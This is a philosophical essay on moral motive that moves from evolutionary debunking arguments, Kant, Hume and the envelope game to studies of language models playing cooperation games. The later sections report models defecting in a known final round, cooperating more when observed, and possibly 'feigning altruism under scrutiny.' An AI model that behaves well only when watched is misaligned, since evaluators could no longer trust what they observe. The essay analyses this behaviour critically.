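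This doesn't defeat third-factor replies, since few realists think that evolution made people morally perfect, but it means they have to be defended one belief at a time. Such a reply works quite well for the belief that favours should be returned, because returning one usually benefits the original giver, keeps a useful relationship going and harms nobody else. It works badly when returning the favour harms outsiders, as it would if the mayor gave the builder his contract. Selection may also have left people without a belief in duties to those who can never return anything.

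However, well-being doesn't support the whole belief. Suppose the woman has one free Saturday. She could spend it helping her neighbour or helping a stranger who needs it slightly more, and nobody would know which she chose. Most people think the favour gives her a reason to choose her neighbour. But if well-being is all that matters and no further cooperation depends on her choice, she should help the stranger. Brosnan's reply supports returning favours as a generally beneficial practice, but it doesn't show that she owes her neighbour something because of what he did. That obligation is also the part of the belief that Wiegman and Dale's explanation would debunk. A realist who wants to keep it would have to say that gratitude is valuable in itself and explain why selection would have led people to that value.

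### Did natural selection produce the belief?

Arnon Levy, who criticised the cake-sharing models, and Yair Levy argue in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* that the evidence for the evolutionary premise is poor.

Some critics suspect that Street chose examples that suited her argument. Many people believe that racism is deplorable or that they should protect future generations, and it is hard to see how either belief would have helped anyone reproduce. A belief that men may kill their stepchildren might have helped, yet it is far from common. Moral views about slavery and the position of women have also changed within a few centuries, which is much too fast for natural selection to explain.

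Levy and Levy's objections to the reciprocity models are closer to the present question. Most of these models concern only two players at a time, while real moral rules often involve many people. The models also explain why people return favours, but not why they believe they should. Levy and Levy ask what difference the belief would have made if our ancestors were already returning favours. Joyce answers that it kept them from giving in to temptation.

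They object to Joyce on separate grounds. People also need to resist temptation in non-moral matters, such as storing food for the winter or refusing another slice of pie, so if selection produced a special kind of judgement to help them resist, it is unclear why that judgement should be moral. If selection instead produced judgements about what people ought to do and believe in general, the debunking argument might discredit our standards of evidence, including those that support the theory of evolution. They also cite brain-imaging studies that found no region active in all moral judgements and only in moral judgements, although Joyce's theory doesn't strictly require one.

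Their evidence on whether the belief about favours is universal is weaker. They cite experiments in which people in many societies divided money with a partner, and the offers people made and accepted varied a good deal. But in the simplest of these games, one player just decides how much to give the other, who has done nothing to earn it. That measures generosity, not whether people think they should return a favour. The survey of 60 societies by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked directly for returning favours, and the only case it found of people disapproving of cooperation concerned property.

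A belief can be universal without being a product of natural selection. Levy and Levy compare some moral rules to covering one's head in the sun, which people everywhere might do because it is a sensible solution to a common problem. People could have worked out that favours are worth returning, and taught their children to return them.

This would be a setback for evolutionary debunking, but it would help realists less than it seems to. If people adopted the belief because it was useful, its truth still plays no part in explaining why they hold it. Street says at the end of her paper that her dilemma arises for any good causal explanation of our values that doesn't mention moral truth, and that Darwin's explanation is only an especially clear case.

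Levy and Levy reply that social learning may be sensitive to truth, as it plainly is in science and technology. That is a reasonable hope where mistakes are easy to notice, as when a badly made rope snaps. But a culture would discover that its beliefs about favours were mistaken only if those beliefs also caused trouble that its members could recognise, and people can be wrong about what they owe one another for a very long time without any such trouble.

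### Justification and motive

The woman can escape the dilemma by giving up realism. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that debunking arguments presuppose that moral truth is objective. If it isn't, there may be no independent truth that selection could have led her away from. On the kind of view Street favours, she ought to return the favour if she would still think so after comparing that belief with everything else she values. This holds even though selection supplied many of those values. She can still be mistaken, for example if her wish to favour her own group conflicts with values she holds more deeply.

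On this view, if the hive-bee people's belief that they should kill their brothers fitted perfectly with everything else they valued, it would be true for them. Many people become moral realists because they find that hard to accept.

Whichever view is right, the argument is about whether her belief is justified, not about her motive. She may help her neighbour because she is grateful and doesn't want him to hurt his back. If she reads Street and becomes unsure whether anyone owes anyone anything, she can still help him for those reasons. And if realists proved that people ought to return favours, someone who returned them only so that others would keep helping him would have a true belief, but his motive would still be selfish.

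## The shopkeeper, the envelope and moral motive

A shopkeeper charges every customer the same price, so a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant used this example to distinguish doing the right thing from doing it for the right reason. In a busy town, a merchant who overcharged children would soon lose business. Kant held that if the shopkeeper is honest only because honesty is good for trade, his honesty has no moral worth.

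Kant's standard was so high that he also denied moral worth to people who help others simply because they enjoy spreading happiness, although he thought they deserved praise. Most people would accept concern for others as a moral motive, but the shopkeeper isn't acting out of concern for the child either.

The "sensible knave" in David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, follows it most of the time, and cheats when he can do so safely. The shopkeeper may be a knave who hasn't yet had a safe chance to cheat. If a tourist will leave on the next train and never tell anyone what she paid, he loses his reason to charge her a fair price. In the same way, a player facing tit for tat loses the reason to cooperate steadily when the chance of another round falls below 2/3.

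Hume admitted he had no argument likely to satisfy someone persuaded by the knave's reasoning. He could only say that honest people feel a revulsion against treachery that no profit outweighs, and that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to one temptation too many and lose their reputations. Several evolutionary theories connect the motive of revulsion with the advantage of a good reputation, arguing that people who feel the revulsion do better because of it.

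### Why honesty spread and why people are honest

Honesty may have spread because it benefited honest people, but they need not be honest for the sake of that benefit, just as loving parents need not be thinking about how many descendants they will have. If customers desert every shopkeeper who cheats them, the shopkeepers who stay in business will all be honest, whether they worked out that honesty is profitable or simply can't bear to cheat anyone.

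Biologists distinguish a behaviour's ultimate cause, the reason selection favoured it, from its proximate cause, the mechanism that produces it in an individual. A motive is a proximate cause. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson used this distinction to argue that a disposition can evolve because it benefits its owner's genes and still consist of concern for someone else.

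They also argued that selection might favour real concern over a selfish substitute. Suppose one parent of a crying baby wants the baby to be well, while another wants only to stop feeling upset by the crying. The second parent will help reliably only if she gets upset every time the baby needs something and believes that helping is the best way to stop being upset. If she finds that closing the door works too, she may leave the baby without help. The parent who cares about the baby has fewer ways to go wrong, so selection for reliable parents may have produced parents who care.

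The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that selection could instead have made the selfish parent help reliably, for example by giving her an unshakeable belief that only helping would relieve her distress. This seems possible, so Sober and Wilson's argument makes unselfish motives plausible but doesn't prove that they exist. Sober and Wilson also didn't think psychologists had settled the matter. In experiments by Daniel Batson, participants watched a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Most of those who felt empathy for her offered even when they were free to leave. This is hard to explain if they only wanted to stop watching something unpleasant, but they may have wanted to avoid feeling guilty afterwards.

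Evolutionary game theory can't show whether cooperation has a moral motive, since its models are compatible with any motive that produces the right behaviour. Many of the models don't even require players to understand the game. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that players who copy whoever is doing well probably don't understand it, since a player who did would compare the likely results of each move.

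Selection could even produce people who are honest with the tourist. *Why humans might help strangers* suggests that if being seen to be unhelpful does more damage than helping when nobody is watching, selection may favour people who behave most of the time as though someone is watching. But two shopkeepers could charge the tourist the same fair price for different reasons. One might be unable to shake off the feeling that word will get out, in which case he is still protecting his reputation. The other might treat her fairly whether or not word gets out.

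### Korsgaard's stricter demand

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought people were too reluctant to credit other animals with good motives. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), he attacked what he called veneer theory, the idea that morality is a thin cultural coating over a selfish nature. Chimpanzees put their arms around the losers of fights, and capuchin monkeys may refuse a piece of cucumber when a neighbour gets a grape for the same task. De Waal argued that human morality grew out of sympathy and reciprocity like theirs.

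The philosopher Christine Korsgaard agreed with him about veneer theory in a reply printed in the same book, but she argued that a kind motive is not enough to make a creature a moral agent. It must be able to judge its own motives and act on that judgement. A chimpanzee that consoles another may act out of sympathy, but a human being can also ask whether sympathy is a good reason to act, and decide that it isn't. An employer may notice, for instance, that she is about to hire a candidate because she feels sorry for him, and that this would be unfair to the others.

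Her test measures an ability, so it gives different results from a test of motive. Kant's shopkeeper passes because he could ask himself whether profit is a good enough reason for honesty, even if he never does. The chimpanzee probably fails, although its motive may be much better than the shopkeeper's. Selection for sympathy could therefore produce creatures that have something close to a moral motive but aren't moral agents, and selection for intelligence could produce moral agents who are knaves.

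De Waal largely accepted this. In his response he distinguished moral sentiments, social pressure to follow rules, and the kind of judgement and reasoning Korsgaard had in mind, and he agreed that other apes have little of the last. The two disagreed mostly about how much of this the word "morality" should cover. Korsgaard's demand has stronger implications for theories of cooperation, many of which hold that helping without thinking is admirable. A gangster may be loyal to his boss without ever considering what he might lose by it, but by her standard he should have asked whether that loyalty was a good reason for what he did.

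### Cooperating without looking

Suppose you ask two colleagues to proofread a paper. One agrees at once, and the other first asks how many pages it has. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) use an example like this to ask why people trust those who help without working out what they will have to give up. They answer with a model called the envelope game.

Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, reduced it to a single round with four steps:

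1. Chance makes the first player's temptation to defect either low or high, and the answer goes into a sealed envelope.
2. The first player opens the envelope or leaves it shut, and the second player sees which she does.
3. The second player stays or walks away. If he walks away, both get nothing.
4. If he stays, the first player cooperates or defects.

The first player is the one who may be tempted. Let the payoffs be:

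| | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 | 1 |
| First player defects, low temptation | 1 | −5 |
| First player defects, high temptation | 4 | −5 |
| Second player walks away | 0 | 0 |

Both players know the probability p that the temptation is low. We can solve the game by working backwards. If the envelope is still shut, defecting gives the first player p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, on average. Cooperating gives her 2, so it is at least as good as defecting when 4 − 3p ≤ 2, which means p ≥ 2/3.

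If she has opened the envelope, she will cooperate when the temptation is low and defect when it is high. The second player's expected payoff from staying is then p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5, so staying is worthwhile only if p is at least 5/6.

When p is at least 2/3 but below 5/6, then, he will deal with her only if she leaves the envelope shut, and once it is shut she has reason to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues prove the general condition,

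(c_h − a)/(c_h − c_l) ≤ p < −d/(b − d),

where a and b are what cooperation brings the first and second players, c_l and c_h are what the first player gets from defecting when the temptation is low or high, and d is what the second player gets when she defects under high temptation. One probability from each range shows how the outcome changes:

| Chance that temptation is low | First player's average from defecting unseen contents | Second player's average if she has looked | Outcome |
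|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | −1.4 | He walks away |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | −0.5 | She doesn't look, and cooperates |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 | She looks, and cooperates only if temptation is low |

When the chance of a low temptation is 3/4, he would walk away if she looked, and she would get nothing. If she leaves the envelope shut, she gets 2 points and he gets 1. A quarter of the time the envelope contains a high temptation, and she takes 2 points when she could have had 4. Anyone who knew what was inside and saw only her last move might think she had made a sacrifice.

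If temptation is rarer, as at 0.9, he can put up with an occasional betrayal, so she gains nothing by not looking. If it is too common, as at 0.6, she would defect even without looking. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to cooperate without looking when defecting would greatly harm their partners and bring themselves only a modest gain.

The original game by Hoffman and colleagues has many rounds, and defecting always earns a player more in the current round than cooperating. Suppose cooperation brings the first player 1 point per round and each round has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, so the relationship is worth 5 points to her. The temptation to defect is 2 points three quarters of the time and 9 points otherwise. If she looks at the temptation before choosing, she will defect when it is 9, because that is more than the relationship is worth. If she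 doesn't look, she can go only by the average of 3.75 points, which is less than 5, so she does better to cooperate. Cooperation can therefore last in cases where it would break down if she looked.

Players don't have to reason this out. Hoffman and colleagues ran the replicator dynamics from thousands of random starting points, and some populations settled on cooperating without looking. Hilbe and colleagues started with first players who always defected and second players who always walked away, and cooperating without looking could still emerge as players imitated those who did better. The models therefore offer an evolutionary explanation for why some people feel it would be wrong even to consider what they could gain from a betrayal.

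### Is the player who doesn't look principled?

Hoffman and colleagues think their model shows that "authentic altruism" is possible. Others trust altruists more because altruists pay attention only to the good they can do, and over a lifetime this trust can be worth more than the sacrifices they make. They also think the model explains why people judge an act by its motive, as Kant did, because a motive is good evidence of what someone will do when the temptation is greater. Robert Trivers made this point in 1971 about people who make amends out of calculation, whose calculations may later lead them to cheat.

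This explains well why onlookers care about motives, but Kant cared about them for a different reason. If the shopkeeper dies tonight, nobody can use his motive to predict what he will do, but Kant would still say that his honesty had no moral worth.

The first player in the one-round game is also less principled than she seems. Once she has left the envelope shut, cooperating earns her 2 points and defecting earns 1.75 on average, so a sensible knave in her position would cooperate too. She differs from Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who knowingly passes up a gain to keep an agreement.

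She also has a good reason to cheat earlier, by secretly opening the envelope. If she could do this without the second player knowing, he would stay, and she could cooperate when the temptation was low and defect when it was high. She would then average (3/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) = 2.5 points instead of 2. Hoffman and colleagues assume that she can't look secretly, because people who deliberate take longer to answer, ask revealing questions, and sometimes blush or stammer. That is plausible in conversation, but less so when someone has a week to reply to a letter.

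### Frank on emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank had proposed a different answer in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions such as guilt, anger and love commit people to acting against their immediate interests, and that people with these emotions do better because others can tell they have them.

One of his examples concerns a man named Jones, who owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, so if Smith thinks Jones is perfectly rational, he can steal the briefcase without fear. But if Smith knows that Jones gets furious about theft and would go to court without calculating the cost, he leaves the briefcase alone, so Jones's temper protects his property.

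Guilt can do the same for trust. Suppose that betraying her partner would make the first player in the envelope game feel guilt as bad for her as losing 3 points. Then she can open the envelope, find the high temptation, and still prefer the 2 points from cooperating to the 4 − 3 = 1 that a betrayal would be worth to her. If the second player can see that she would feel this guilt, he can let her look inside the envelope.

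Frank's theory thus explains people who know what they are giving up, while the envelope game explains people who avoid finding out. Hoffman and colleagues object to Frank's account that people might have evolved to be visibly in love today and leave tomorrow. Their own model assumes only that people can't gather information about what they would give up without showing it. Frank's assumption that feelings are visible does have some experimental support. He, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before they played a single Prisoner's Dilemma in private, and the participants could predict better than chance which of the others would defect.

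They also made plenty of mistakes, as Frank's theory would predict. He illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Defectors can pass for cooperators unless someone spends 1 point to inspect them. A cooperator who does so can find another cooperator and end up with 3, while one who skips the inspection gets 4h on average, where h is the proportion of cooperators.

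Inspection is worth the money only when 4h is less than 3, that is, when h is below 3/4. Below that level, cooperators inspect, find one another and earn more than the defectors, who can only pair with each other and get 2. Above it, cooperators stop inspecting, and defectors earn more by exploiting them. The population settles at three quarters cooperators and one quarter defectors. So if selection produces people with real scruples because others trust them, it also produces defectors who imitate them, and the imitators do best when nearly everyone is sincere.

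### Do people stop calculating when others watch?

In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested the idea in two online experiments. Participants first decided whether to give up some money to help someone. In one experiment they could choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. In the other, Jordan and colleagues measured how long participants spent deciding. Each participant then played a trust game with a second person. The second person could send the participant money, the experimenters tripled it, and the participant decided how much to send back. Some of the second players could see only whether the participant had chosen to help, while others could also see how the participant had made that decision.

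Participants calculated less when the second player could see them doing it. Jordan and colleagues also reported that helpers who hadn't calculated received more trust and deserved it, since they sent more money back.

Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from the same journal, mostly with much larger samples, and found a significant effect in the original direction in 14 of them. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the study by Jordan and colleagues among the failures, in the entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Holzmeister and colleagues tested one finding from each paper and warn that a result may not apply to the paper's other findings.

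In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the cost-checking experiment with 1,306 pairs of people. Participants learned that someone had entrusted 10 pence to another player, who had kept all the proceeds. They could use some of their own 10 pence to help the victim. They knew helping would cost between nothing and 10 pence, and they could check the exact cost, which was always 5 pence. In the trust game that followed, the second player also had 10 pence and could send any part of it.

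| | Didn't check the cost | Checked the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants whose partner could see whether they checked | 31% | 69% |
| Participants whose partner could not see | 22% | 78% |
| Share of the 10 pence that partners sent to helpers | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Share of the tripled money that helpers sent back | 48.7% | 43.5% |

The differences in checking and in what helpers sent back were clear. The difference in trust was too small to be statistically significant. Among people who had answered at least seven of eight questions about the rules correctly, it was larger, at 68.3 against 62.7 per cent, and just significant.

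The envelope game may explain why the difference in trust was so small. It predicts a reward for not looking only when a partner who looks is a bad risk, and in this experiment helpers who checked the cost were a good risk. Each penny sent to a helper became three pence. Helpers who had checked returned 1.3 pence of that on average, and those who hadn't returned about 1.5 pence. If the second players had known this, those who wanted only to make money would have sent everything to either kind of helper. They were in much the same position as the envelope game's second player when the chance of a low temptation is 0.9.

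Helpers who didn't check didn't make more money on average either. They received about 19 pence after tripling and kept 9.8, while those who checked received about 18 pence and kept 10.3. Helpers who didn't check were trusted with slightly more money, but the extra they gave away was greater than the extra they received.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that anger is similarly a readiness to punish without looking at the cost. Engeler and Raihani found that people who could pay to punish the cheat also checked the cost less when a partner could see (54 against 67 per cent). But partners did not trust punishers more for failing to check, and if anything sent them slightly less. This may not count against Hoffman and colleagues, since Jones's temper was supposed to deter thieves, not earn trust. The result does suggest that people admire a refusal to calculate only when they already approve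 of the act.

### Principle because only principle is trusted

The evidence fits two opposing accounts of moral motive. On the more hopeful account, selection produced people of real principle because others would trust nobody else. Partners look for signs of calculation, which are hard to hide. The surest way for people to seem not to be considering what they could gain by betrayal is not to consider it, so those who didn't had an advantage. That advantage is the ultimate cause of their character but plays no part in their deliberations. If it did, they would be calculating, and the advantage would start to disappear.

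The money that helpers sent back supports this account. Nobody could reward or punish them for what they did in the last step of the trust game, so Hume's knave would have kept everything. Helpers sent back more than two fifths whether or not they had checked the cost, and those who hadn't checked sent back the most. This generosity is difficult to explain as a tactic, although some participants may have been following a habit that usually benefits them outside the laboratory.

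People also seem to look for generosity that could not have been a tactic. In the experiment reported in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014), some participants divided a sum of money without knowing that a trust game would follow, while others knew that their choice might matter later. A generous division won more trust if the person who made it had not known about the game and the partner could be sure it had really happened. Participants who had been mean lied about their division when they had the chance, and then proved untrustworthy.

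### The refusal to look as a strategy

On the less hopeful account, refusing to look is just a more sophisticated form of the shopkeeper's self-interest. He has noticed that customers dislike seeing him calculate, so he does it where they can't see. The first player in the envelope game would also look secretly if she could, since this would gain her an extra half a point. Selection should therefore favour people who calculate only when no one is watching.

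Some of Engeler and Raihani's participants did behave like this. Out of every hundred in each group, 22 left the cost unchecked when their partner couldn't see, and 31 did so when their partner could. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 9 of those 31 didn't check because their partner could see. The other 22 apparently would have left it unchecked anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people do this only for show.

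Ignoring the cost is a sign of commitment, but people can be committed to their own interests. Some of those 22 didn't check the cost because they had no intention of helping, whatever it was. Participants who neither checked nor helped sent back only 15.7 per cent in the trust game, the lowest figure of any group.

Even strict obedience to a rule can be strategic. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, model people who can contribute to a common project and may later receive a stranger's trust. Under a flexible norm, people who seem to have a good excuse can skip the contribution and keep their reputation. Under a rigid norm, anyone who fails to contribute loses the next person's trust, whatever the excuse.

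The people in this model differ only in how much they care about the future. For example, one person values the next round at 40 per cent of the present one. Contributing lowers his payoff by 0.5 now, and a stranger's trust raises it by 2 in the next round. Under the rigid norm, he contributes because the trust he secures is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to him now, which is more than 0.5. If a false excuse works 40 per cent of the time under the flexible norm, skipping the contribution loses him, on average, only 60 per cent of that 0.8, or 0.48. This is less than the 0.5 he would give up by contributing, so he makes an excuse.

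Once a stranger has trusted him, he would lose 1 by repaying the trust and secure future trust that is still worth only 0.8 to him, so he cheats. Someone observing his first decision under the rigid norm would see a man who does his duty and makes no excuses. Lie-Panis and colleagues offer their model as a partial explanation of why people treat some duties as absolute, and it is a good one. The model also implies that someone can follow an absolute rule while it benefits him and abandon it when it stops doing so.

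Neither account is likely to be true of everyone. Frank's example suggests that a population will contain both sincere people and impostors, and Engeler and Raihani's figures look like such a mixture. It would be more useful to know which kind a particular person or machine is, especially for anyone who has to rely on them. Kant thought that people could not be certain even of their own motives, since a secret impulse of self-love may lie behind what feels like duty.

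The best evidence of a moral motive would come from someone who looks at the temptation and still does the right thing. Suppose a nurse discovers that her hospital is hiding fatal mistakes. A lawyer tells her that if she reports them she will probably lose her job and never get another like it, and she reports them anyway. In the envelope game at 3/4, her partner would have left as soon as she called the lawyer, because he assumes that anyone who sees a high temptation will give in to it. The game rewards players for not looking, and it doesn't include any player who can see a high temptation and resist it.

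Yet the phone call doesn't count against the nurse's character. She may have children to support, and it would have been irresponsible not to find out what she risked by speaking up. Frank's theory can account for her, because a person who would feel terrible about keeping quiet can know the risks and still speak up. She may be moved by concern for the patients or by a wish to avoid her own guilt, and Batson's experiments left that same question open.

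## Language models in repeated games

The nurse's report is good evidence of a moral motive because she stood to lose by it. Researchers can put a language model in a similar position by removing, one at a time, the ways it benefits from cooperating. If the model still cooperates when it can't be rewarded in a later round, or when the other players can't see what it does, self-interest becomes a weaker explanation.

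Cooperation that survives such a test need not be moral, though. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the last round too, because it can't tell that round from any other. A language model has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. It may make a generous move only because people in that situation often do, or write that they would. The tests therefore have to separate three explanations, which predict roughly the following:

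| Change to the game | A self-interested player | A player who cares about its partner | A player who imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players know which round is last | Defects in it | Keeps cooperating | Cooperates less near the end |
| Other players won't see the move | Cooperates less | Keeps cooperating | Cooperates a little less |
| Every payoff is ten times larger | Plays the same | Plays much the same | May play differently |
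| The partner is a stranger, for one round | Defects | Keeps cooperating | Sometimes cooperates |
| The rules come in other words or another language | Plays the same | Plays the same | May play differently |

The predictions about caring assume a partner who has behaved well, since people can care about someone without letting them take everything.

### The last round

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The basic Prisoner's Dilemma had the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and lasted ten rounds, which the models knew from the start. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released newer models, but the differences between these are instructive. The table gives percentages of cooperative moves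 in this game and others like it:

| | First round | Last round | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100 | 57 | 93 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 0 | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3 | under 3 | 2 | 1 |

Gemini 3 Pro played as Hume's knave would. Against tit for tat, cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points. Defecting only in the last round earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, and defecting in the last two earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30, so the best plan is to defect only in the last round. The Gemini 3 models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and it often mentioned trust and reputation until the ninth round, then strategy and defection.

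Claude Opus 4.6's 57 per cent cooperation rate in the last round is harder to interpret. People usually cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time when they know a round is the last. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not have applied last-round reasoning. The model's other figures make the second possibility quite plausible, because a player close to tit for tat that ignored the round number could have produced the same result. Overall, the model cooperated 93 per cent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after defection. At those rates, it would cooperate 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round if about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in the ninth. Its opponents were fixed strategies, some of which always defected, and it played each of them only once per game.

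### Being watched

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) told models either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. Three models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the choice was public, compared with 3.9 points for two ordinary chat models. When the choice was anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect reputation than against one with a slightly worse reputation, as if choosing whoever was easiest to exploit. All five were small models that anyone can download, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

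Hiding a model's choices from the other players is better at exposing concern for reputation than at ruling it out. If the model then cooperates less, being seen by the other players mattered. But a model that cooperates just as much may still be acting with the researchers in mind, since they can see its choices and it may treat the whole exercise as an examination.

### Generous partners

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would become more generous when playing with generous partners, and whether they would remain more generous afterwards. They used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded.

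Ten players started with 10 tokens each and played for ten rounds. In each round a player could put any share of its tokens into a common pot, which the researchers tripled and divided equally. A player who put in one token got 0.3 back and gave the other nine players 2.7 between them. Each player therefore did best by giving nothing, even though the group did best if everyone gave everything. Some groups included one or two simple programs that always gave everything. Hu and colleagues also varied whether players saw individual contributions or only the average, and whether they expected the game to end after ten rounds or to continue indefinitely. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 108 games.

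Without generous programs, the models typically began by contributing about 55 per cent of their tokens, and the share fell by around 3 percentage points a round. One generous program nearly stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. Making individual contributions visible helped about as much as adding one generous program.

To find out why, the researchers had each model predict what the others would give, and then split its contribution into parts:

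contribution = what the others gave + error in the prediction + willingness

Willingness here is the model's contribution minus its prediction of what the others will give. If a model predicts 50 per cent and gives 45, and the others give 60, its prediction error is −10 and its willingness is −5.

In groups with two generous programs, the models underestimated the others by about 5 points more than in groups with none, and their willingness was about 4 points lower. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models were taking advantage of the generous programs, and that the rise in cooperation hid a decline in moral preference.

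The calculation doesn't support that. A model that always gives 50 per cent has a willingness of 0 if it expects the others to give 50 as well. If two of the nine others instead give everything and the rest still give half, the others' average rises to 61. A model that predicts this correctly has a willingness of −11, although it still gives 50.

After the tenth round, each model played a single game with "9 new strangers". The researchers told it nothing about the strangers' past behaviour and kept only the last summary of its own beliefs. Models that had played with generous partners did not give significantly different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 tokens out of 10 on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave generously, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

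Hu and colleagues infer that the models followed a norm without absorbing it. But a model doesn't change permanently while it plays. Anything it has learned from its partners is in the text it receives, and the researchers had removed most of that text. People who forgot the previous ten rounds might not carry much over either. One would also expect no carry-over from a model with a settled character, just as a thoroughly honest person wouldn't become more honest after a week with honest people. The amounts the models gave are better evidence about motive. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave generously to strangers it would never meet again, which self-interest doesn't explain.

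GPT-4.1 behaved differently in groups where contributions were visible and two programs gave everything. There, it gave more than it expected the others to give. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon" effect, saying that the model feigned altruism under scrutiny and reverted to self-interest once the scrutiny ended. But their results show that GPT-4.1 continued to give more to strangers if it had come from one of these groups. Besides letting others see what the model gave, visibility also let the model see that two of its partners were giving everything.

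### Counting words

The researchers also counted Chinese keywords in the models' written reasoning to look for motives. With two generous programs in the group, words about risk fell from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters, and words about self-interest fell from 1.31 to 1.29. Words about cooperation stayed at 1.75. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had stopped worrying about risk without becoming more moral.

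These changes are tiny, with words about risk falling by three in 10,000 characters. Counting words from these lists also can't separate a motive from its opposite. The list for self-interest includes the words for "keep", "wealth" and "oneself", so a model that wrote "I shouldn't keep my wealth for myself" would score three times for self-interest.

Even a better word count would be weak evidence of motive, because a father who pulls his daughter out of the road is unlikely to mention duty, and a swindler may talk about trust at length. The written reasoning may also have had little to do with the choice. Counting words can't show whether the two were connected. The researchers who studied pricing tested this by rewriting the models' plans.

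### One round with a stranger

Newer models mostly fail to cooperate with a stranger. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated often, and it seemed to choose almost at random. The other eight, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected essentially every time.

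In Affonso's repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash had cooperated 57 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 39 per cent. Their cooperation seems to depend on there being more rounds to come, as strategic cooperation does.

Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar their decision-making was to the other player's, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 to always cooperating at 100. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the good of both players, which suggests that they weren't cooperating out of loyalty to their own kind. Many models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a model that expects an 80 per cent chance of the same move, and defection otherwise, can expect 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points from cooperating and 1 from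 defecting. Written reasoning is weak evidence of motive here too, but it at least fits what these models did.

### Thinking for longer

If models cooperated out of habit, more reasoning might make them cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated much less in a one-round group game when the researchers had it reason through more steps first. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between reasoning models and other models. In each round, each of seven players received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared pot. Players could also join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4.

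The evidence that reasoning itself made the models selfish is weaker than the paper's title suggests. One reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, rising from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. These models are now old, and there has been no steady trend since. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but was back at 48 per cent for GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

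Some free-riding may also come from miscalculation. Jung and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often worked out the best move for a single round and ignored the rest of the game. They added a reminder that appealed only to the model's own score, saying that such a move might not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B had already cooperated more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and the reminder strengthened this reciprocity, widening the gap from 53 to 80 percentage points.

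### Larger numbers and other languages

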